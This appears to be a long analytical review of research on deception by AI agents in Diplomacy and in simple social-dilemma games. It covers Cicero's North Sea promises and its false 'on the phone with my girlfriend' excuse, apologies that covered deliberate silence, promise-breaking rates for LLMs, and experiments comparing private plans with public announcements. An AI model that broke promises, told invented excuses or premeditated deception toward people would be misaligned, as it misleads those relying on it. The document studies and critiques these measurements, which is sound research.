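Nothing in the published design made Cicero correct itself. The scheduler, which decided when Cicero should write and to whom, did not take the intents into account, so a new plan did not prompt a new message. If Cicero did write to England again, a candid warning would help England defend itself, and the value filter was designed to discard such messages. Cicero would end the turn with a promise-action mismatch even though none of its messages had conflicted with its plan when it wrote them.

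### The honesty claim and the North Sea messages

In a public question-and-answer session, the Cicero team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its planned moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, said that Cicero performed better when it did not lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered specific questions honestly.

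In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim after examining transcripts of Cicero's games. In their main example, Cicero plays France. By their account, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made its promise to England.

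The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation, in which Cicero makes England an honest promise and later gets a better offer from Germany. Cicero could still have changed its plan twice, first towards England and then back to Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Cicero could have updated its intent between any two of the messages. The essay also describes the first message to Germany as a question about which of them should move to the North Sea, which sounds less settled than an agreed invasion. Even so, it rejects the innocent reading as absurd. Cicero told Germany that England thought it had French support, and left England to act on that belief.

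The messages show that Cicero told England and Germany incompatible things, and that it described England's mistaken belief to Germany without correcting it. They do not show which orders the planner had chosen when Cicero wrote to England. If those orders included the support, the promise matched the plan at the time, and Cicero abandoned it afterwards. Otherwise, the language model contradicted its intent and the correspondence filter failed to catch the contradiction, as it did with 7 of the 20 contradictions in the tuning data. A record of the intent behind each message would show which happened.

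Neither explanation requires any part of Cicero to have set out to win England's trust in order to exploit it. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how dialogue affects long-term relationships. That makes "premeditated" hard to defend in its ordinary sense.

The value filter also complicates the developers' defence. The filter scored each candidate message by how well Cicero's intended orders would do once the recipient had read it. When Cicero was about to attack, a reassuring message would tend to score better than a candid one. If the language model wrote a false reassurance by mistake and the correspondence filter let it through, the value filter would tend to keep it. Cicero could therefore send useful falsehoods more often than it would through chance errors alone, even though no part of it had decided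 to lie.

The two sides also use different definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately leave out the system's own beliefs and goals. Cicero could meet that definition without the intention that its developers deny. However, showing that Cicero deceived systematically requires evidence of how often it caused false beliefs, and Park and colleagues present selected cases.

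One of those cases involved not a change of plans but a false statement about the past, which the intents did not cover. Cicero went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had picked up inventions of this kind from human players' chat, and the developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce them. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have increased the player's trust, but imitation is enough to explain why Cicero wrote it.

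### Silence and apologies

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped to develop Cicero. In Zijlstra's account, Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, but it stopped writing to a player once it had chosen a move that the player would dislike. The candidate messages were all honest about the move, and the filter for strategic value rejected them all.

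If Cicero's plans still included working with the player, it often opened the next turn by apologizing, with the excuse that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an understandable mistake if Cicero did not use the excuse on them repeatedly, and Cicero kept both its gains and its ally.

The silence was concealment, and also selective disclosure if Cicero had meanwhile told another player about the move. The apology was a false statement about the past, because Cicero did process each incoming message and replan after it. Zijlstra presumes that the language model had learned the phrase from people, who often say it after a silence. Together, the silence caused by the filter and the imitated excuse misled the player much as a deliberate scheme would have.

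Zijlstra gives no counts, and one detail does not match the supplement. The value filter described there removed only the worst three of eight candidate messages, so it could not by itself have stopped Cicero from replying. The other filters may have rejected the rest, or the scheduler may have decided not to reply. Zijlstra also recalls that Cicero sometimes failed to answer an ally who had proposed a worse plan. Goff's statement that Cicero usually answered honestly may therefore apply only to the questions it answered.

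### Lies marked by the people who told them

Cicero's intent is the closest thing it has to a record of what it meant. Human players can say what they meant, and *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) had them do so during play. The sender marked each message as truthful or a lie, and the receiver marked whether it seemed truthful. The instructions defined lying as saying something one knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Each message falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was a lie and whether the receiver suspected one. In one sample conversation, as the relationship between Italy and Germany breaks down, Italy lies about having lied.

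The dataset contains about 17,000 messages. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 915 of them, all sent to or from the winner of one game. The paper's score for random guessing implies that the senders had marked about 5% of these messages as lies.

Receivers were poor at spotting lies. Their F1 score, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of suspicions that were correct, was 0.247. They would get this score if they caught a quarter of the lies and a quarter of their suspicions were correct. Random guessing scored 0.093. The best classifier trained on the dataset reached 0.318, and GPT-4 reached about 0.30 when it revised its first guesses using feedback from another run of GPT-4. Those experiments date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

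A better judge would still lack information that the sender has. Even if it compares messages with orders, it cannot tell a promise the sender later abandoned from one the sender never meant to keep, and a lie about trust or friendship may have no matching order. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals where deception is likely, which may show that a player stood to gain from lying but not that the player lied. The sender's label records what the sender believed at the time, before the orders and their results could influence anyone's judgement.

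*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on games between people and Cicero that used a similar labelling system. In a sample of 1,611 messages from human players, the senders had marked 75 as lies. Experts who reviewed the same messages identified 16 lies, only 3 of which the senders had marked. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would have missed 96% of the lies that senders admitted to.

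Sender labels also have weaknesses, because players may forget to mark a lie, prefer not to admit one, or disagree about whether a hint counts, and nobody can check what they believed. In one exchange, Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France agrees, marks the reply as true, and then moves into Burgundy. France may have changed its mind or mislabelled the message. Its label is still better evidence of what it meant than a judge's label, but its order is better evidence of whether Germany could rely on it.

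### Twenty-four games against Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The players knew they would face an AI. They marked each message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as a truth or a lie. They could also count broken commitments, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt was deceptive as lies, so the definition of a lie was somewhat broader than Peskov and colleagues' definition.

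Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages may have contributed little. In 180 separate games among seven copies of Cicero, the researchers let three copies send messages and kept the other four silent. Playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 extra supply centres. The most useful form of communication was worth only 0.2 more than sending random old messages, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens the suggestion by Park and colleagues that deception helped Cicero to win the North Sea game by a wide margin, but does not refute it, because a person might be deceived by a reassurance that another copy of Cicero would ignore.

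The researchers also used software to look for broken commitments. It translated each message into the moves the sender had committed to, and flagged the message if any of those moves was missing from the final orders. The table shows the results beside the players' own labels.

| Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie | Software flagged a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
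| Human to human (2,276) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human to Cicero (5,151) | 273 (5.3%) | No label | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to human (6,960) | No label | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.8%) |
| Cicero to Cicero (13,319) | No label | No label | 77 (0.6%) |

Wongkamjan and colleagues give lower rates than the table for the lies that people marked, 0.6% to other people and 3.7% to Cicero, because they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Their rate for Cicero is about six times their rate for other people, but people also sent most of their messages to Cicero. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that type of recipient, as the table does, shows that people lied to Cicero a little under three times as often as to each other.

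People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but their suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 messages from other people that they doubted, only 5 were lies that the sender had marked. They may also have mistaken Cicero's confusion for dishonesty. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a university news article, co-author Jonathan May says that Cicero repeated things Diplomacy players had said before and that its messages did not reflect what it was doing. His assessment is harsher than that of Cicero's developers, who found 93% consistency, but they judged single messages in selected situations, while he was describing whole games.

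Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero, partly because the detection software flagged human messages more often. However, when experts checked 4,792 messages, only 20 of the 39 it had flagged were deceptive, and it had missed 8 others. The software also could not detect false promises of alliance, which were common among the human players, so it probably undercounted human deception.

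The comparison also depends on counting per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game and people sent about 107, so the same number of broken commitments would give Cicero about half the rate. The software flagged nearly the same number per seat in each game, about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. Neither the per-message rate nor the per-seat rate accounts for how many commitments each side made.

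Human players' own labels are better evidence that they meant to deceive. They marked 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies, close to the rate in the game that Banerjee and colleagues analysed. Cicero did not label its messages, so the study has no matching figure for how often its messages conflicted with its plan.

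## Promises compared with orders when general models play Diplomacy

Cicero's planner gave the language model the orders its messages were supposed to match. A general-purpose model playing Diplomacy has no such planner. It writes its messages and then its orders, and nothing in the software makes the two agree. *Democratizing Diplomacy* measured how often four models, each playing France, broke their promises. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the lowest average rate, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the highest, 51.2%. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 gives the same figures as the 2025 preprint.

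The team calls these mismatches between promises and actions betrayals. Some probably were, but others may have been blunders, offers that the other player turned down, or threats that France did not carry out.

### How the promise tracker works

The team tracked promises in eight games per model. In its benchmark games, the tested model always plays France, and Devstral-Small, a fairly small model, plays the other six powers. The players negotiate for three rounds before each set of moves, and play stops at the end of 1925. The standard prompt instructs every model to aim for world domination and to "expand aggressively", but does not mention lying.

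Two copies of GPT-4o act as judges. One copy, the finder, reads France's messages from a phase. For each message it reports whether there is a promise, quotes the words that make it, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. It also sorts the promises into four types:

- defence, such as a non-aggression pact or an offer of protection
- neutrality, such as staying out of someone else's war
- offence, meaning a joint attack
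- support, usually for another unit's move

If the finder sees several possible promises, the team keeps only the one with the highest confidence score. The other copy of GPT-4o, the checker, compares each remaining promise with France's next set of orders and marks it as kept or broken. France breaks a promise of peace by attacking the partner or supporting somebody else's attack on them, and breaks a promise of help by failing to provide it. The betrayal rate is the share of promises marked as broken.

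### Betrayal rates by type of promise

Each cell below gives the percentage of promises of one type that the model broke, with that type's share of all the model's promises in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other four by weighting each rate by its share.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) | 34.2% |
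| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | 44.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) | 51.2% |

The calculated figure for Kimi-K2 matches the published average. Gemini's is one percentage point lower than the published 35.2%, probably because the team averaged the rates of individual games.

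Kimi-K2's high total comes partly from the kinds of promises it made. Almost half were offers of joint attack, which all four models usually broke. With Gemini's mix of promises but its own rate of breaking each type, Kimi-K2 would have had a total of 48.4%, while Gemini would have had 39.8% if the mixes were swapped. The mix of promises therefore explains between 3 and 6 of the 17 percentage points between the two models in the last column.

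Most of the remaining gap comes from promises of defence and neutrality, which Kimi-K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini. The two models broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate.

All these rates are for France playing against mostly weak opponents, so they may not carry over to other settings. In simpler games where players announce a move before making it, *When Agents Lie* found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost always deceptive in another.

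### Promises that need an order

All four models broke most of their promises to attack or support, and kept most of their promises to defend or stay neutral. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models have some grasp of how keeping a promise can hurt them strategically, and break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

Carelessness could also explain why a model keeps a promise to stay out of a province but breaks a promise of support. A model playing France can keep a promise to stay out of Burgundy by doing nothing, marching somewhere else, or forgetting the promise. To keep a promise of support, it has to remember the promise, pick the right unit and write a valid order naming the other player's unit and destination.

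The software also makes some promises harder to keep. According to the appendix to *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the prompt for writing orders lists each unit's legal moves and the ways it can support France's other units, but not the ways it can support another power's units, which the model has to work out from the map. After negotiating, each model writes itself a summary of what it has agreed and whether it intends to comply. According to the instructions, it will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it may forget a promise it left out of the summary.

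The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders that models wrote in the benchmark. If a model still has no valid order after a retry, the software makes the unit hold. If these errors were equally common among promised orders, they would break at most 14% of promises that needed a single order, far below the 60% to 78% of attack and support promises that the models broke. However, the errors are probably not spread evenly, because the team found that models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong.

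A model can also break promises with valid orders by leaving its units in place. Before the team rewrote its prompts to discourage holding, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. A model that holds most of its units will fail to join many of the attacks it proposed, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Mistral-Small broke 78.1% of its offensive promises, the highest rate in the table.

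Blunders explain broken promises of neutrality less well than broken promises of support, because to break neutrality France usually has to send a unit somewhere it said it would not go. The difference between Gemini's 10.4% and Kimi-K2's 29.9% is therefore better evidence of how the models treat their partners than the high rates for support. But the difference may also depend on which powers each model made promises to. France cannot reach Turkey in the first turns, so it cannot break a promise to leave Turkey alone. A model that promised peace mainly to distant powers would look more reliable than one that promised it to Germany. The team found that models betrayed their immediate neighbours more often, which may be partly because neighbours are easier to reach.

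### What counts as a promise, and for how long

The finder's instructions define promises broadly, counting phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. Suppose France writes to England, "Let's attack Germany together," and England refuses. If France then leaves Germany alone, the checker could mark a broken promise even though the players had no agreement. Such errors would mainly raise the broken-promise rate for joint attacks.

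Conditional promises cause a related problem, because the checker is instructed to judge by the sender's later actions, with no mention of whether the recipient met the condition. Threats often have the same "if you do this, I will do that" form, so if France threatens Italy and then relents, it might count as having broken its word. The finder labels each promise as conditional, specific or general, but the published table combines all three. The team could use the labels to report a separate rate for specific promises, which would be easier to interpret.

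The tracker covers only the next set of orders, so it can miss the most deliberate betrayals, including one that *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes at length. In autumn 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, sent Italy the ultimatum mentioned earlier, which offered peace and a French move to Tuscany if Italy withdrew two armies. Devstral-Small, playing Italy, complied.

In spring 1908, Kimi-K2, playing France, wrote in its diary that moving its army from Tuscany to neighboring Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings, and it ordered the invasion. Three sets of moves separated the invasion from the ultimatum. The tracker would have compared the 1906 promise only with the 1906 orders, so it would have missed the betrayal unless France had promised Italy peace again in spring 1908.

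The short window can also cause betrayals to be recorded when none occurred. If France promises in spring to support an English attack in autumn, the checker may look for that support in the spring orders and find none. The tracker could therefore overcount broken promises of help and undercount broken pacts, which may exaggerate the difference between these two types of promise.

### Two promises and one order

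The rule that keeps only the most confident promise matters most when France tells two players different things, as in the earlier example where it privately promises the same army's support to both England and Germany. If the team applied the rule to each message separately, both promises count. France can keep only one, so its betrayal rate for that turn is at least 50%. If the team applied the rule to the whole phase, only the promise that the finder rated clearer counts, and the rate is 0% if France kept that promise and 100% if it didn't.

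Neither version of the paper specifies which it was, but the published percentages suggest that the rule probably applied to each message. If the table pools the promises from all eight games, Mistral-Small must have made at least 32 offensive promises, because no smaller number can give a rate of 78.1%. These were 5.4% of its promises, so it must have made at least nearly 600 in total. Eight games that stop at the end of 1925 contain at most 400 sets of moves, so the tracker must have kept more than one promise in some phases. This reasoning fails if the table averages the rates of separate games.

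If the rule did apply to each message, incompatible promises to different players raise the betrayal rate, but the rate does not show how often players made such promises. A player who promises Belgium to two rivals can receive the same score as one who keeps one promise and breaks another. The team has released its game data, so other researchers could check whether the broken promises conflicted with promises made to other players in the same turn.

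### How much judge error could matter

To test the judging, the team had three judges label 50 messages. They agreed on 84% of the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With these figures, chance agreement is 68%, which is how often two judges would agree if each gave the more common label to a random 80% of messages. Much of the 84% agreement may therefore come from one label being common.

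All three judges were GPT-4o, run at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The test therefore measured how consistently one model answers, not how often it is right. If GPT-4o misreads rejected proposals as promises, all three judges will probably make the same mistake. The test also seems to have covered how the judges identified promises, since the team describes it as a check on messages. The paper gives no separate agreement figure for whether France kept those promises.

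A simple calculation shows what judge error could do. Assume, purely for illustration, that the checker is right 84% of the time, both when France kept its promise and when it broke it. If the true betrayal rate is t, the checker will report

0.84t + 0.16(1 − t).

Correcting for random errors would lower Gemini's rate from 35.2% to about 28% and raise Kimi-K2's from 51.2% to about 52%. Random errors push every rate towards 50%, so they would make the two models look more alike than they are. The correction would widen the gap between them from 16 points to about 24.

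The 84% in this example comes from agreement between judges, which is not the same as accuracy. A checker that was 84% accurate would mark about 16% of promises as broken even if the model had kept them all, but the table shows only 10.4% of Gemini's neutrality promises marked as broken. Unless that is a fluke of a small sample, 84% cannot be right for every type of promise, and the checker was either more accurate on promises of neutrality or more inclined to mark them as kept. Correcting the rates properly would require labels from experienced Diplomacy players.

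### Whether the winners were the liars

Alex Duffy, first author on *Democratizing Diplomacy*, also built *AI Diplomacy* for Every and wrote about it in June 2025. According to the article's subtitle, the best models had "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". In a launch note, Every described OpenAI's o3 as a master manipulator that lied its way to victory, and reported that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

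An Every newsletter, available in audio on ElevenReader, reports that o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, a press report from Xataka On, says the alliances lasted more than 40 turns and describes o3 as creating "parallel realities" for different players. That sounds like o3 telling different players contradictory things, but the report describes memorable games and doesn't count how often this happened.

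The promise tracker cannot confirm these accounts because the team did not publish rates for o3 or any Claude model. Two other results fit them. In one game described in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, o3, playing Russia, offered Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, a ceasefire in return for Constantinople. Turkey agreed, but on the next turn Russia took Constantinople and also moved to capture Ankara. By autumn 1905, Russia had taken Turkey's last supply centre. The team also had models rate their relationships with the other powers, from enemy to ally. As they gained supply centres, models other than Claude Opus 4 rated the other powers as increasingly hostile.

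The evidence that lying helps models win is weaker. The team's game score adds up the years a model survives and the supply centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 39.5, well within the uncertainty of about 3 points on each score, although Gemini broke far fewer promises. Mistral-Small's rate of broken promises was between the other two, but it scored only 31.1. Three models are too few to show a trend, but there is no sign in these results that breaking promises separated strong players from weak ones.

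Another experiment suggests that agreements may have held o3 back. On average, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the models could not negotiate (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points when they could, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). The team suspects that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, which would be surprising in a model that wins by betraying them. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from talking, and the team did not report a test of whether the two leads differed.

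Models can benefit from lying when researchers tell them to lie. The researchers replayed a turn set in 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and instructed the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, with success meaning that another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies both did markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, so the result may reflect what persuades Mistral-Small more than what works in Diplomacy.

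A chart that circulated in September 2026 reportedly gave a very different ranking from Every's, with Claude models lying most and GPT-6 Astra winning with little lying, though it is unclear what the chart counted as a lie. Both rankings could be accurate, since Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025 and later Claude models may play differently. A model can also refuse to attack its allies but lie freely about other things, which would give it a low betrayal rate and a high rate of false statements.

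### What training to win does to the messages

The models in these experiments had no special training in Diplomacy. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same game software to train a large Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. They compared a training run in which play improved with one in which it did not. The two runs produced 6,400 game transcripts in total.

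The model earned 1 point for each supply centre it gained and lost 1 for each it gave up, with a smaller bonus for having more centres than it started with. It also earned 0.02 points for every message it sent before a set of moves, and lost points for faulty commands. The reward did not depend on whether its messages were true or whether it kept its promises.

To find out what changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which match recognisable themes. They ran a different model, Gemma 3, over transcripts from the successful run and looked for patterns that became more or less common. They also had language models summarise the games and propose trends. To test the proposed trends, they showed people one short excerpt from early in training and one from late in training, and asked which came later.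 Telling people about a trend should help them choose correctly if the trend is real and visible.

In its messages, the model increasingly spoke as an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. Telling people about this raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points. A hint about ultimatums raised it by 32 points, and a hint about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain" raised it by 52.

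The evidence on deception is much weaker. One proposed trend, drawn from the summaries, was that the model increasingly offered peace or demilitarised zones just before attacking. People given this trend as a hint did 23 points worse than people without it. Language models judging excerpts did better with a similar hint about proposing pacts while secretly planning an attack, but the improvement could have been chance (p = 0.653).

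The model's honesty may still have changed during training, despite these results. The excerpts were 250 tokens (roughly 200 words), and few would contain both a peace offer and the attack that followed. Yan and colleagues suspect that short excerpts put trends of this sort at a disadvantage. The study with people was also small, with 277 answers spread over 18 trends and split between questions with and without hints. Comparing promises with orders in complete games from early and late in training would be a more direct test.

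In one diary entry from the transcripts, the model, playing France in spring 1901, recorded that it had formed an alliance with England against Germany and had also agreed with Germany to keep Burgundy demilitarised. The two agreements are not strictly contradictory, because France could attack Germany elsewhere and leave Burgundy empty. However, if the model presented the Burgundy agreement to Germany as a sign of friendship, it told England and Germany incompatible things about its intentions. A tracker that only checked whether French armies entered Burgundy would not detect this inconsistency.

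During training, the model also learned to send duplicate messages, which were rewarded, and began to write duplicate diary entries, even though these earned no reward. Repeated messages distort counts of both broken promises and contradictions, so anyone comparing a model before and after this training would need to remove the duplicates first.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the learned habits helped an untrained model by giving it a list of ten, with examples. Its average score as France rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The list included ultimatums, non-aggression pacts and reflection on manipulation, but also bold openings and a focus on attacking Germany, so the improvement can't be attributed to deception or even to the messages. The improvement is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. The researchers describe ten games with the list and ten without. If the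 spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games in each group would put the p-value slightly above 0.05, and it would take about twenty in each to reach 0.006.

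## Private plans compared with public statements

When a model playing Diplomacy breaks its word, its orders don't show whether it meant to keep the promise. *When Agents Lie* gets closer to an answer by having models write a private plan before they announce anything. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the plan already contained the deviation more than 90% of the time. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, from largely the same research group, seems to find the opposite. Its nine models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, and their reasoning didn't mention the promise in about half of these cases. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two experiments asked the models to write.

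### Three records of one round

In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five language models play simple games with known payoffs. One is Diner's Dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal is worth 5 points to the person eating it and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Switching from cheap to expensive gains a diner 5 points and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 points to their share of the bill, so they score higher with the expensive meal whatever the others order. But everyone scores 3 if they all order cheap meals and only 2 if they all order expensive ones.

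In each round, every model first writes a private plan stating what it intends to do, what it will say in public and how it will react to the others. The models then announce their choices one after another, and each can read the earlier announcements. Finally, each model reads all the announcements and privately makes its real choice, which doesn't have to match the one it announced.

This invented round shows what the plan adds:

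| Diner | Private plan | Announcement | Order | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Premeditated deception |
| Ben | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Impulsive deviation |
| Cleo | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Intended deception, not carried out |
| Dev | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest |
| Eli | Expensive | Expensive | Expensive | Honest |

Ana and Ben look the same from their announcements and orders alone. Both promised a cheap meal, ordered an expensive one and scored 4.4, while Cleo and Dev scored −0.6. Their private plans show that Ana had chosen the expensive meal before promising the cheap one, while Ben switched after the announcement. Eli counts as honest despite raising everyone's bill, because the labels depend only on whether the plan, announcement and order match.

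The researchers summarise these labels as a premeditation rate:

premeditation rate = broken announcements that also differed from the plan / all broken announcements.

Ana and Ben broke their announcements and only Ana had planned to, so the rate in this round is 50%.

The method can still misclassify a change of mind as a plan. Suppose Ana planned to order the expensive meal, heard Dev promise a cheap one, sincerely decided to do the same, and then gave in to temptation and ordered the expensive one. The log would be identical to the one in the table.

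The definition of premeditated deviation is also ambiguous in games with more than two possible actions. If a player plans to catch five fish, announces two and catches three, the published formula counts the deviation as premeditated, but the accompanying text excludes such cases because the action didn't match the plan. The published figures don't show which rule the researchers applied.

### How often the models had planned it

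*When Agents Lie* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. Each condition had 20 runs of ten rounds. After every round, the models rated how far they trusted each other, and these ratings appeared in the prompt for the next plan.

Besides Diner's Dilemma, the models played:

- El Farol Bar, where going out pays only if fewer than half of the players go
- Tragedy of the Commons, where a lake collapses if the players catch too many fish
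- Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone does badly unless somebody gives up a small gain
- Public Goods, where players profit from a shared pool whether or not they pay into it
- Weakest Link, where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort

The table covers groups of five copies of the same model. Each cell gives the percentage of announcements the model broke, followed in brackets by the share of those breaks that the researchers labelled premeditated.

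| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (over 99%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
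| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% (none) | 25.0% (75%) |

Together, the models broke 49% of their announcements, and 79% of those breaks were premeditated by this measure. The figure of more than 90% applies to the conditions with the most deception, such as GPT-5.2 and Llama in Diner's Dilemma. In Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, the announcements that GPT-5.2 broke had almost always matched its plans.

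The paper's abstract describes a single model ranging from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, and elsewhere the paper gives that range as 0% to 98.6%. In the detailed results, however, the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's. Claude's deviation rates over ten rounds ranged from 0% to 61.9%. One model covered the whole range only in the first round, when Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link and broke every one in Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods.

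The payoffs help explain this swing. In Weakest Link, a player who slacks off when everyone else makes the maximum effort lowers their own score, so there is no reason to promise full effort and then withhold it. In Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive meal always raises a player's own score, and a false promise might persuade others to order the cheap one. Claude's honesty in Weakest Link is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in games where lying could improve its score.

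Models also broke a smaller share of their announcements as they gained experience, from 70% in the first round to 44% in the last, averaged over all 18 conditions. This did not always mean they cooperated more. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude's rate dropped from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, but its average score stayed at almost exactly 2, so it must have kept ordering expensive meals and only stopped promising cheap ones.

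Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements in Diner's Dilemma, but its average score of 2.99 is possible only if nearly everyone ordered cheap meals. It was therefore doing the reverse, announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, which saved the other diners money. Its plans contained this mismatch almost every time, so a high premeditation rate does not by itself show intent to exploit anyone.

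A false announcement also does harm only if it influences somebody. When one Llama played Diner's Dilemma with four copies of Claude and announced first, it averaged 0.02 points and they averaged 2.62. The researchers suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk. However, when two Llamas played with three copies of GPT-5.2, the Llamas scored 2.85 points more than their opponents.

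### Promises that the model did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* uses the same six games but plays each only once. The prompt assigns the model its promise instead of letting it choose one. The software works through every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, including promises that no sensible player would make.

The overall rate of broken promises was 56.6%. Eight of the nine models broke between 54% and 68% of their promises, while Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, broke 29.4%.

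For comparison, a player who ignored the assigned promise would still sometimes keep it by chance. Such a player would break 50% of promises in the three games with two possible actions and 83% in the three with six, for an average of 67%. GPT-5-mini's rates match these figures almost exactly. Most of the other models broke fewer than 67% of promises, so the promise may have had some influence on them, though often not enough to change what they did.

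The models broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and score each case from 1 to 5 for signs that the model recognised it was breaking its promise. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement, and 5 means it treats the announcement strategically, for instance by noting that nobody can see the final choice.

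The paper concludes that most promise-breaking occurs without voiced awareness, but its own counts are less clear-cut. The judge gave a score of 1 to 49.6% of the cases, and adding those that mention the announcement but don't acknowledge departing from it brings the total to 54%. Only three models got a 1 in a majority of their cases: GPT-5-mini (83%), GPT-5-nano (81%) and Qwen3-30B (59%). At the other end, Qwen3-235B got a 1 in 19% of its cases and a 5 in 27%.

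A score of 1 is also weak evidence that a model had overlooked its promise. The researchers asked for only brief reasoning, so a model might have left out a promise it had considered and dismissed. They also note that some companies filter their models' reasoning before releasing it. The researchers relied on a single judge and reported no comparison with human labels.

### Why one experiment finds plans and the other does not

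The two results are compatible. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* gives the model a ready-made promise, so the model cannot have made it while planning to break it. Researchers can only check whether the model mentions the promise when choosing an action. In *When Agents Lie*, the model is prompted separately for what it will do and what it will say, so a model that intends the two to differ has an obvious place to write that down.

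Asking the model separately what it will do and what it will say may also encourage the mismatch, since a person given both questions might reasonably infer that the answers can differ. The prompt describes the game as strategic and tells the model to maximise its outcome. Later prompts in the round show the model its plan again, which may make it more likely to follow it.

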